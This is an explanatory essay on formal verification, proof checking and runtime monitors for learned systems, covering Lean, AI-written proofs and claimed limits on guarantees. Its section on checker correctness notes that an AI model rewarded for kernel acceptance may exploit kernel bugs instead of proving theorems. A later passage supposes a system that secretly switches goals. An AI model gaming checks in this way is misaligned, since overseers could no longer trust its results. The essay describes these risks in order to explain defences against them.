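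Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. A rule that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian. It would be enough for the braking program if the network never overestimated the distance to an object. This requirement is precise, but proving it takes a model of how a street turns into a picture. One set of competition problems uses a neural network as this model. It generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers to vary the surroundings, and the verifier checks that a second network estimates the distance correctly. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can produce, but how closely those pictures match real streets has to be measured.

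### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes system-level guarantees for advanced AI. These guarantees would need a world model that describes the effects of an AI's actions, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the actions meet the specification according to the world model.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argued that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verifiers can handle. He added that proofs treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would be worthless. He also argued that a world model would only move the problem, because someone would then have to show that it matches the world. He criticised a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for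 making DNA should require proof that each sequence is harmless to people, which he said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Andrew Dickson made a similar case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He pointed out that engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars but proved nothing about the landing itself, and a faulty transistor could still have caused a crash. He also argued that nobody can collect enough data about the starting state of a human body or a society to prove what will happen to it, and that the owner of a machine can't easily tell whether it is the machine described in the proof.

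*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature, and a proof that relies only on this limit is valid as long as the limit holds. The braking proof for wet roads works the same way. The programme also doesn't promise certainty. Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, notes that a specification can contain probabilities, so a proof might show that the risk of some failure is below 1%. The plan is mostly to check what an AI proposes to do, which doesn't require a proof about all of a large network's parameters.

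For DNA, the reply suggests checking whether any protein of a possible virus could help it enter a human cell. This would not require simulating a whole body, and it would err on the safe side by also blocking some useful gene therapies. But it would miss sequences that cause harm in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin. It would also depend on predictions of how proteins bind, which can be wrong. Masters and colleagues altered a protein's binding pocket to keep ATP out and found that leading networks still placed ATP there, so a proof based on such a network could rule out a real danger.

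Safe limits are a sound idea, and they answer the objection that a model must be perfect. They work where scientists know which limits hold, as they do for brakes and power grids. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach suits well-understood fields and seems unpromising for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. It also predicts that AI will help people write world models much faster. AI has already made proofs and verifiers much easier to produce, as Vibecheck shows, but people can test a verifier against known answers, which don't exist for a model of society.

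### Proving which facts force an answer

The proofs so far give guarantees without explanations. A verifier may split a problem into thousands of cases and bound the network's output in each, and someone who read them all still wouldn't know why the network recognises a lorry. But the same tools can prove that an explanation is correct.

Suppose a bank gives applicants points for four facts and approves anyone with at least five:

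| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Steady job | 3 |
| Low debt | 2 |
| Owns a home | 2 |
| Long credit history | 1 |

An applicant for whom all four are true gets eight points. Her job and low debt together force approval, because they give her five points whatever the other facts are, but neither is enough alone. An *abductive explanation* answers "Why?" with a set of facts that together force the output, but would not if any one were left out. A *contrastive explanation* answers "Why not?" with a set of facts that would have to change to alter the output. If she lost both her job and her long credit history, she would have four points and the bank would refuse her, but losing only one would not change the decision.

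Adding up points doesn't work for a neural network, so a verifier has to check whether the output can change when some facts are fixed and the others can take any value. This is the robustness question with a different range of inputs. The search for an explanation starts with all the facts fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing a fact again if freeing it lets the output change. The facts still fixed at the end are the explanation.

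The order in which features are freed can change the explanation. Freeing the credit history first, then the home, leaves the job and low debt, which are both needed. Freeing the job first leaves low debt, the home and the credit history, which also add up to exactly five points. Both results are abductive explanations, but only the first is as small as possible. To be sure of finding a smallest explanation, a program may have to compare a huge number of combinations, and this problem is in general harder than an NP-complete one.

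Finding any one explanation takes one check per fact. That is practical for a bank with 20 facts and a small network. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so at 100 seconds per check the procedure would take three and a half days, and the result might be a list of a thousand pixels. Explanations for some simpler models take much less time to compute. Marques-Silva reports that fast methods exist for decision trees, and that formal explanations for random forests were quicker to compute than informal ones.

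He also uses them to argue against the idea that simple models need no further explanation. Suppose a decision tree tests income and then debt, and approves everyone with low debt on both income branches. The path for an approved high-income applicant is "high income and low debt", although low debt alone is enough for approval. Such paths can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. This weakens Rudin's case a little, but in a short tree a reader can see the redundancy by looking at the other branch.

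Researchers can shorten an explanation by giving up some certainty. In the bank example, a steady job alone leads to approval in six of the eight combinations of the other facts, so it is a 75% explanation if all eight are equally common. They rarely are, and some may be impossible. Even a fully proved explanation shows only that certain facts are sufficient for the answer, not how the network computes the answer from them.

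### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an understanding of how a network computes its answers to shorten proofs of its accuracy. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works.

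The researchers studied the parameters and found that the network gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can therefore consider two or three numbers at a time, and there are only about 262,000 combinations of three. The proof checks how much more weight a larger number gets than a smaller one, and whether that is enough for the network to output the right answer in the worst case.

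The shorter proofs guaranteed less accuracy than the network had. The explanation covered the main pattern in the parameters but left a remainder that looked like noise. In use, this noise mostly cancels out. A proof that doesn't examine every input has to assume that all of the noise pushes towards the wrong answer at once, as an attacker's changes to a picture do. These worst cases add up from one step of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

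Those transformers lacked the layers of ReLUs that larger ones contain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed such a layer in a network that adds numbers on a clock face. They found that the layer estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per ReLU, which let them bound its behaviour without running it on every pair of numbers.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to test rival explanations of how their networks worked. The networks combined two reorderings of five objects, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. Proofs based on earlier published explanations guaranteed nothing useful about the networks' accuracy. A proof based on their own, more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times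 as fast as trying every input. This is a stricter test than checking a circuit on examples, because an explanation that fits only those examples can't support a proof about every input. But a computer can try all 14,400 inputs in seconds, so the speedup saves little time, and nobody has yet produced such a proof for a language model in everyday use.

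## Surrounding a learned system with checks that can be proved

No verifier can yet prove much about a network as large as a chatbot's. Engineers can instead check each of the network's outputs, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Most people can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but would take far longer to find those two factors. The check doesn't depend on how the factors were found, so it works just as well if they came from a neural network.

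In the usual design, a learned *proposer* suggests an output, such as a proof or a steering command, and a small *checker* accepts or rejects it. If the checker is correct and receives correct data, every output it accepts has the property it checks for. This guarantee doesn't depend on the proposer, so engineers can retrain the proposer without proving anything again. The guarantee doesn't cover how often the proposer succeeds.

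A checker makes an unreliable proposer usable if the proposer can make enough attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, independently of the others, then 500 attempts will include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to read all 500 attempts to find the roughly five that are right.

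The design needs a property that people can state precisely and a safe fallback for when the check rejects an output. Mathematics is the easiest case, because a conjecture is already a precise statement and a rejected proof wastes only computing time.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. It has two layers, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. A large outer layer translates what a person or an AI model writes into a minimal logical language. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the translated proof step by step. If the outer layer produces a faulty step, the kernel rejects it.

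A short example shows what the kernel does. Lean builds the whole numbers by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding one, and it defines addition by two rules:

a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

The claim that 0 + n = n is not one of the two rules, but it follows from them in two steps. For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If the claim holds for some number k, the second rule gives 0 + (k + 1) = (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1, so it also holds for the next number. The claim therefore holds for 0, 1, 2 and every number after that. The kernel checks that each step applies a rule correctly, so it can confirm a claim about infinitely many numbers without testing them one by one. It checks a proof of several million lines in the same way.

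### AI proofs in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, about 45% came with some Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts that had none. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

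The withdrawals are weak evidence that the Lean proofs are more reliable. All three came from the same error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error in a random manuscript would probably have been in one without Lean code. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a wrong sign.

People can't check so many manuscripts quickly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of them formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the manuscripts without Lean proofs (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)).

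A much longer proof followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published the proof only as Lean code, 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. One kernel checked it in 28 minutes.

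Human referees had struggled with far shorter proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was "99% sure" that the proof was right. Hales then started a project in 2003 to have a computer check it, which finished in 2014. Mathematicians can now have AI do most of this work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own results.

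### Whether the theorem is the intended one

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless Lean version that allows a, b and c to be zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

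This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would alert people to the problem. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might write it as "above every number there are primes p and q that differ by at most 2" and forget to require that p and q be different. The same prime could then serve as both p and q, so the statement would follow from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might announce that AI had proved the conjecture.

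Such mistakes are harder to rule out for some theorems than for others. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib, where experts had reviewed it. But when the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which were not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that they are right, presumably because a proof that follows a known theorem so closely would probably fail if the definitions were wrong.

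For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't attempt to prove the main claim. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but people who know only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the computer has checked the main claim.

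### Whether the checker is correct

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs, and AI is good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to reports on flaws found in August 2026 that could have let the kernel accept a false proof. An AI model that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof may learn to exploit such a flaw instead of proving the theorem. The Lean Language Reference therefore puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends stricter checks for them.

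One defence is to check each proof with several kernels. Lean now comes with four extra ones, including con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche's checking method can't lead to a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. The official kernel checked that proof. This is slightly circular, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it.

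The compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions could still introduce an error, as other compilers did in the tests of CompCert. The developers therefore made a second version in Rust and proved that it follows the same method. A false proof would probably pass both versions only if the two compilers had matching bugs. All of Lean's kernels accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

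### Proofs that nobody understands

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language, which would take a little over eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge first put the length at 250,000 pages, but later said that was a joke. He thinks most of the proof is probably unnecessary.

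The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Lean code isn't a proof yet, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. But the code does establish that the hypothesis is true, which is all that many mathematicians need, because they have published results that depend on it. Those results now hold unconditionally, even though nobody can explain why.

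An explanation may also come later. OpenAI's manuscripts included a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that, a few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his field to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for this work of digesting proofs. The work is easier once a computer has checked the proof, because the people simplifying it know that the result is true.

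### Programs written by AI

Software developers can divide the work in the same way. When people describe a program informally and let an AI model write it, the model may write plausible but incorrect code, and the description may not match what they want. A proof solves only the first problem.

A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. It proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original, at every compression level. This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't show that the library makes files smaller.

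No program could also meet a requirement that every file must shrink. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two files would end up with the same compressed version and the program couldn't tell which one to restore. People want *typical* files to shrink, and developers have to test for that on a sample. A single program can therefore need a formal guarantee for one requirement and a statistical guarantee for another.

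### A safety monitor and a backup

If a checker rejects a learned controller's steering or acceleration command, the car needs another command to follow. Engineers therefore add a simple *backup controller* that they can prove safe. The checker, called a *monitor*, lets the learned controller drive as long as the backup could still take over safely.

For the car approaching a broken-down lorry, the backup can simply brake. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and assumes wet-road braking of 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second. It accepts a proposal only if the car could still stop in time after following it for the next tenth of a second. At 20 m/s, with the lorry 63 m ahead, two possible proposals give:

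| Proposal | Gap after 0.1 s | Distance then needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 60.99 m | 61.1 m | Reject |
| Keep the same speed | 61 m | 60 m | Accept |

The proof works like the one for 0 + n = n. At the start of the journey, the car can stop in time. If it can stop in time at one check and the monitor accepts the next proposal, it can still stop in time at the following check, because the monitor accepts only proposals that ensure this. If the monitor rejects the proposal, the backup applies the brakes and the car stops before reaching the lorry. The learned controller can therefore never drive the car into the lorry, however bad its proposals are, as long as the measurements and the assumed braking are right.

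The price is lower performance. Imagine a lane of cars, each 5 m long, travelling at 20 m/s with enough space to stop even if the car in front stops dead. The number that pass each hour is

3,600 × speed ÷ (gap + length of car)

If the monitor assumes dry-road braking, it requires a gap of 35 m and lets 1,800 cars through. If it assumes wet-road braking, it requires 60 m and lets through about 1,110, or 38% fewer, but it prevents the crash at 51 km/h that happened when a car programmed for dry roads braked in the rain. A monitor could use the longer gap only when a sensor detects rain, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor.

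A bad learned controller could also make the car stop so often that nobody would want to use it. Stopping isn't always safe, either. A car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps going, and an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to be able to fly it.

### Hybrid designs for self-driving cars

A monitor needs an estimate of the car's surroundings, which is hard to get from a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The hybrid design of Sifakis and Harel splits this task into separate steps. A neural network recognises objects, and another part combines the results with stored knowledge, such as detailed maps, to update an explicit model of the surroundings. The system then follows explicit rules to choose goals and calculate how to steer and brake. For short-term goals such as avoiding a collision, it may have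 to complete the whole cycle in about a tenth of a second.

Sifakis and Harel also describe a trend from trying to prove a system correct before use towards checking it while it runs. Designers can't list every hazard on a road in advance, but a monitor only has to deal with the situation the car is in.

In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) show how much can be proved about the explicit part of such a system. They divide driving into three kinds of situation: following a road, merging into traffic and crossing a junction. Each has its own rules, under which the car approaches cautiously and accelerates away once it is safe. They prove that the rules for each situation are safe, and that switching between them is safe if some simple timing conditions hold, so they don't have to analyse every possible journey.

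At a junction, for instance, a car might need to travel 16 m from a standstill to get clear while another, 100 m away and approaching at 20 m/s, will arrive in five seconds. Accelerating at 2 m/s², the first car takes √(2 × 16/2) = 4 seconds, so it can go. If it can actually manage only 1 m/s², it takes 5.7 seconds and may be hit. The open-source autopilots that Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested often crashed because of this kind of overestimate.

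The proof also assumes that other road users follow the traffic rules. If each car is responsible only for the space those rules give it and drives safely within that space, no cars will collide. A driver who runs a red light can still cause a crash, because the theorem doesn't cover drivers who break the rules.

### When the monitor receives false data

Bozga and Sifakis assume that a separate module has already solved perception. In practice that module is usually a neural network, and if it overestimates the gap to a lorry, the monitor will accept a dangerous command.

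A fixed margin helps if the errors have a known limit. If the network never overestimates a distance by more than 10%, the monitor can divide every reading by 1.1, so it requires a reading of 66 m where the car needs 60 m. Nobody can prove such a limit for every street scene, though, so engineers have to estimate how often the network exceeds it. The chance of hitting the lorry is then no higher than the chance of such an error, provided the braking assumptions hold. The guarantee for the whole car is therefore statistical, even though the monitor's logic has a formal proof.

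A second sensor can make dangerous errors rarer. Suppose a camera and a radar each dangerously overestimate the gap in one encounter out of 10,000, and the monitor uses the shorter of the two distances. If the errors are independent, both sensors will be wrong in one encounter out of 100 million. But if 1% of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray, both will be wrong in about one encounter out of a million. Engineers can't find out how common such shared causes are by testing each sensor separately. Using the shorter distance also makes the car brake whenever either sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there.

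### Copying a network into a decision tree

When a learned controller uses only a few measurements, people may be able to replace it with something they can verify directly. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, trains a decision tree to copy a network's choices. The tree divides the possible situations into boxes and makes one choice in each, so a verifier can check them one at a time.

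A tree fitted only to recordings of the network's behavior tends to work badly. One wrong move can put the tree in a situation that the network never reached, so the recordings contain no example of what to do next. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the system, computes what the network would have done in each situation that arises, adds those examples to the training data and fits a new tree, repeating the process many times.

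VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is costly, which it measures as

weight = value of the best move − value of the worst move

In the video game Pong, the paddle's movement hardly matters when the ball is far away and heading towards the opponent, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the wrong move loses a point, so the weight is large. The weights are needed because a small tree can't copy every move, and they make it prioritize the moves that matter most.

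The researchers extracted trees for a version of Atari Pong, for a simpler toy version of the game, and for the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They proved that the toy Pong tree never loses and that the cart tree keeps the pole stable. Each tree performed as well as the network it copied, but these tasks are easy and the trees received positions and speeds instead of raw images. A tree that had to work from the millions of colour values in a photograph would have the same difficulty as the interpretable models discussed earlier.

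A tree that is easy to verify can still be hard to understand. The one for Atari Pong has hundreds of nodes. Someone can follow the path to a single move but will struggle to keep the whole strategy in mind.

### What aviation certifiers ask for

Aircraft developers traditionally have to show that each part of the software implements a stated requirement and that no code lacks a purpose. This doesn't work for a neural network. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that data determine what a learned component does, a role that instructions play in conventional software. Their group, which included engineers from Airbus, Thales and Safran, named seven main challenges for certification, including specifying what a component should do, showing that its data are representative and verifying the result.

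The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, not systems that act without human oversight. They build on 2024 guidance in which the agency asks for several kinds of evidence instead of a full proof. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, estimate how well the results will carry over to new cases and test how the system responds to disturbances. They also have to give pilots and other users explanations that suit their tasks, and monitor the system in service.

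If too much risk remains after all this, the guidance calls for another layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches off the learned part and hands control to a conventional backup.

By a rough calculation, such a monitor could reduce the testing needed for the learned part from billions of hours to thousands. The target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate. If the learned part makes a dangerous proposal at most once in 1,000 hours, the whole system meets the target as long as the monitor and backup fail to deal with at most one such proposal in a million. Showing that the learned part is this reliable takes only about 3,000 hours of testing without a dangerous proposal.

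But testing alone would have to cover three million dangerous proposals without a failure to show that the monitor and backup are reliable enough. At one dangerous proposal every 1,000 hours, collecting that many in flight would again take three billion hours. Simulation could provide them sooner, if it reproduces the real cases well enough. Otherwise, avoiding those flight hours requires proving the monitor and backup correct, and such a proof doesn't cover errors in the sensor data they receive.

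## Arguments that the conflict is unavoidable

Providing guarantees or explanations often reduces a system's accuracy or speed, or requires more computing power, though better methods may reduce these drawbacks. Since 2024, several authors have argued that part of the conflict follows from mathematics or logic, so no method could remove it.

### Lee on certainty and learning

Lee (2024), in *Certainty or Intelligence*, argues that engineers can't have both proof that a system will always behave safely and a system that adapts to situations it has never met. Adapting means learning from observations. Bayes' rule describes how an observation O should change the probability of a statement S:

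P(S given O) = P(O given S) × P(S) ÷ P(O)

P(S) is the *prior*, the probability of S before the observation. If it is 0, the result is 0 whatever the observation. If it is 1, then P(O given S) equals P(O), so the result is 1. An observation therefore can't change the belief of someone who is already certain that S is true or that it is false.

*Certainty vs. Intelligence* (Lee, 2024) uses the example of an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. An earlier collision threw a pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, but then moved out of traffic with the pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging the person about 6 m.

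Suppose a taxi's software estimates the probability that someone is under the car, and that an unusual drag on the wheels is 50 times as likely if someone is. Each independent reading of this kind multiplies the odds by 50:

| Prior | After one reading | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 96% | 99.998% |
| One in a million | 0.005% | 0.25% | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If engineers had "proved" that nobody could fit under the car and set the prior to 0, no evidence would change the estimate. Only absolute certainty has this effect, since software with a prior of one in a million can still learn.

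A safety proof doesn't require certainty about the car. The braking proof shows that the car stops in time if its brakes can slow it at 4 m/s² or more and some other assumptions hold. If A means that all the assumptions hold and S means that the car stops in time, the proof makes P(S given A) equal to 1, so P(S) is at least P(A). An engineer who is 99% sure that all the assumptions hold should be at least 99% sure that the car will stop in time.

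Now suppose a test stop suggests a deceleration of only 3 m/s², a result 100 times as likely if the assumptions are false. The odds in favour of the assumptions fall from 99:1 to 99:100, a probability of about 50%. The proof is still valid, but it now supports only about 50% confidence that the car will stop in time. The engineer can respond by making the car keep a longer gap. Only the statement "if A, then S" keeps a probability of 1, because it is a logical truth that no road test could refute.

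Lee himself holds that proofs are about models. This supports the reply, because such proofs don't provide the certainty about the system that his argument depends on. He also calls the Bayesian argument "rather trivial" and puts more weight on other points.

One argument is that engineers can't design a system's surroundings, so the system has to keep learning after release, and each change undermines what they knew about the earlier version. This is a problem for proofs about the network itself, but one of Lee's own suggestions largely avoids it. He proposes limiting the actions an AI system can take, as some aircraft limit what a pilot can do. A learned controller can then change every night without affecting the proof about its monitor and backup. Being certain of one statement only rules out learning about that statement. For example, a spam filter can learn to recognise new kinds of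 spam while a fixed rule keeps messages from the user's contacts out of the spam folder.

Lee also suggests that logic and mathematics are products of intelligence, and that intelligence depends on prediction. He points out that language models learned some arithmetic by predicting text, without using the arithmetic circuits of the computers they run on. Even if he is right about where reasoning comes from, prediction and certainty are compatible, because language models now write proofs and a proof checker establishes whether they are valid.

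### Floridi's formula for certainty and scope

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, proposed a numerical law. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, defines the certainty of a system M as

C(M) = 1 − the highest probability of error on any input

A system has a certainty of 1 if it is always right, and 0 if there is even one input it always gets wrong.

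His definition of scope uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. A million random coin tosses have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program has to contain roughly the whole list, about a million bits. If I is the set of possible inputs and O the set of possible outputs, then scope is

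S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

Floridi conjectures that there is a constant k, between 0 and 1, such that every "sufficiently expressive" AI system satisfies

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

A calculator for single-digit numbers can be perfect because it handles so few cases, whereas GPT-4 accepts almost any text and sometimes makes mistakes. Floridi finds support for this intuition in several older results. For example, more expressive logical languages tend to make reasoning harder, and the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method is best on every possible task. He leaves open whether anyone can prove the formula, and suspects that the trade-off is only an empirical regularity.

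### Why the formula fails

*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproved the conjecture using Floridi's own definitions. Floridi did not choose between the two standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity, so the disproof covers both.

In the *prefix* version, no valid program can be the beginning of another, which lets the computer tell where a program ends. An empty program is the beginning of every program, so it can't be valid, and every description therefore takes at least one bit. Scope adds the length of one description for the inputs and one for the outputs, so it is at least 2. Any system that is right at least half the time on its worst input then has C × S ≥ ½ × 2 = 1, which is more than k, so it violates the formula, as even Floridi's calculator does.

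In the *plain* version, an empty program can be valid, so the disproof needs a different argument. There are at most 2^(T+1) − 1 programs of T bits or fewer but infinitely many finite sets of outputs, so for any T, some of these sets have a complexity above T. Immediato takes such a set, assigns a correct output to each input, and considers a system that gives exactly those outputs. Its certainty is 1 and its scope is more than T. Since T can be arbitrarily large, no increase in k would make the formula hold.

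A system can be free of errors and still have no short description. For example, suppose a telephone directory program stores a million random ten-digit numbers and always returns the right one for each name. Describing its set of outputs still takes about 15 million bits.

Floridi could reply that a directory isn't "sufficiently expressive", a term he didn't define formally. But his definition would have to exclude every system that has both high certainty and a scope above k. If he chose it for that purpose, the conjecture would be true by definition and therefore uninformative about AI.

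An earlier paper, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025), objects that engineers can't use the formula because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input. Compressing a file gives only an upper limit on its complexity, which a better compressor might reduce. To conclude from the formula that a system must make mistakes, engineers would need a lower limit on its scope, which compression can't provide. This makes the formula hard to use in practice but doesn't show that it is false, since valid theorems can contain quantities that nobody can compute. The paper also criticises Floridi for treating an AI system in isolation from the people who supervise it. It discusses a previous version of the formula, 1 − C × S ≥ k, which fails for the same reasons as the later one, since both require C × S to be less than 1.

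The disproof leaves open whether the idea would hold under a better definition of scope. Floridi's definition doesn't measure breadth. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) points out that the set of all strings of n bits has 2ⁿ members but a short description, because a program that lists them needs only n as input. A set that contains one random string of n bits takes about n bits to describe. A few lines of code could likewise define every text of up to a million characters, which covers anything a chatbot could receive or write at that length. By Floridi's definition, the telephone directory has a much wider scope than the chatbot.

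Counting the possible inputs instead would not produce a law either. The zlib library that AI rewrote in Lean accepts any file smaller than a gigabyte, far more inputs than there are texts of a million characters, and the proof that it restores the data covers all of them. Unlike a chatbot, the library has a precise definition of the right output. Nobody can write such a definition for a tactful letter or a fair summary. Part of Floridi's intuition therefore holds for tasks that people can't specify, but it isn't a law that relates certainty to the number or variety of inputs.

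### Two limits on guarantees that are theorems

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses this result to prove a limit on safety certificates. An AI system could pursue the goal it was given while running some other program in the background, and switch to a different goal if that program ever stops. Such a system is safe forever only if the background program never stops. A procedure that could determine which systems of this kind are safe forever would solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists.

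The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every system over an unlimited future. An engineer can still check any fixed number of steps by simulation, and people can prove that particular systems will stay safe forever, as with the braking certificate.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system can't be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. Accurate means that it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer; trusted means that people assume it is accurate; and human-level means that it solves every problem people can solve. A simplified version of the argument uses the question "Is it true that you will not answer yes to this question?" Answering yes would make the answer false, and so would answering no, so an accurate system has to decline. But then it hasn't answered yes, so the correct answer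 is yes. Anyone who trusts the system can work this out in advance, and so can solve a problem that the system can't.

The theorem shows a real conflict between a guarantee and ability, but the conflict is much narrower than it sounds. The proof needs only some problems that people can solve and the system can't, and it constructs them from the system itself. A person asked the same question about themselves gets stuck in the same way. The theorem doesn't show that a system that is never wrong must be bad at tasks such as diagnosing pneumonia.

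### The complexity gap theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) also uses Kolmogorov complexity. It treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. Its *complexity gap theorem* states that if g has a much shorter description than the shortest description of f, then g and f must give different outputs for at least one input.

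Suppose f and g agreed on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition and guarantees only that a shorter explanation is wrong for at least one input. Suppose a bank approves everyone with at least five points, except the holders of 1,000 account numbers chosen at random from a billion. Describing the exceptions takes about 21,000 bits. An explanation that mentions only the points is far shorter, so the theorem implies that it is wrong somewhere, but it is wrong for at most one account in a million.

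Rao also claims that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error at the same time. The claim holds only if the error becomes significant as the system grows more complex than its explanation, which Rao asserts but doesn't prove. If the bank had 10,000 random exceptions among a trillion accounts, its full description would be about 13 times as long, but the explanation would be wrong for at most one account in 100 million. A law that required a short explanation with no errors at all could be impossible to obey. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain such a contradiction, but the article requires enough transparency to interpret a system's output, not an explanation that reproduces every output.

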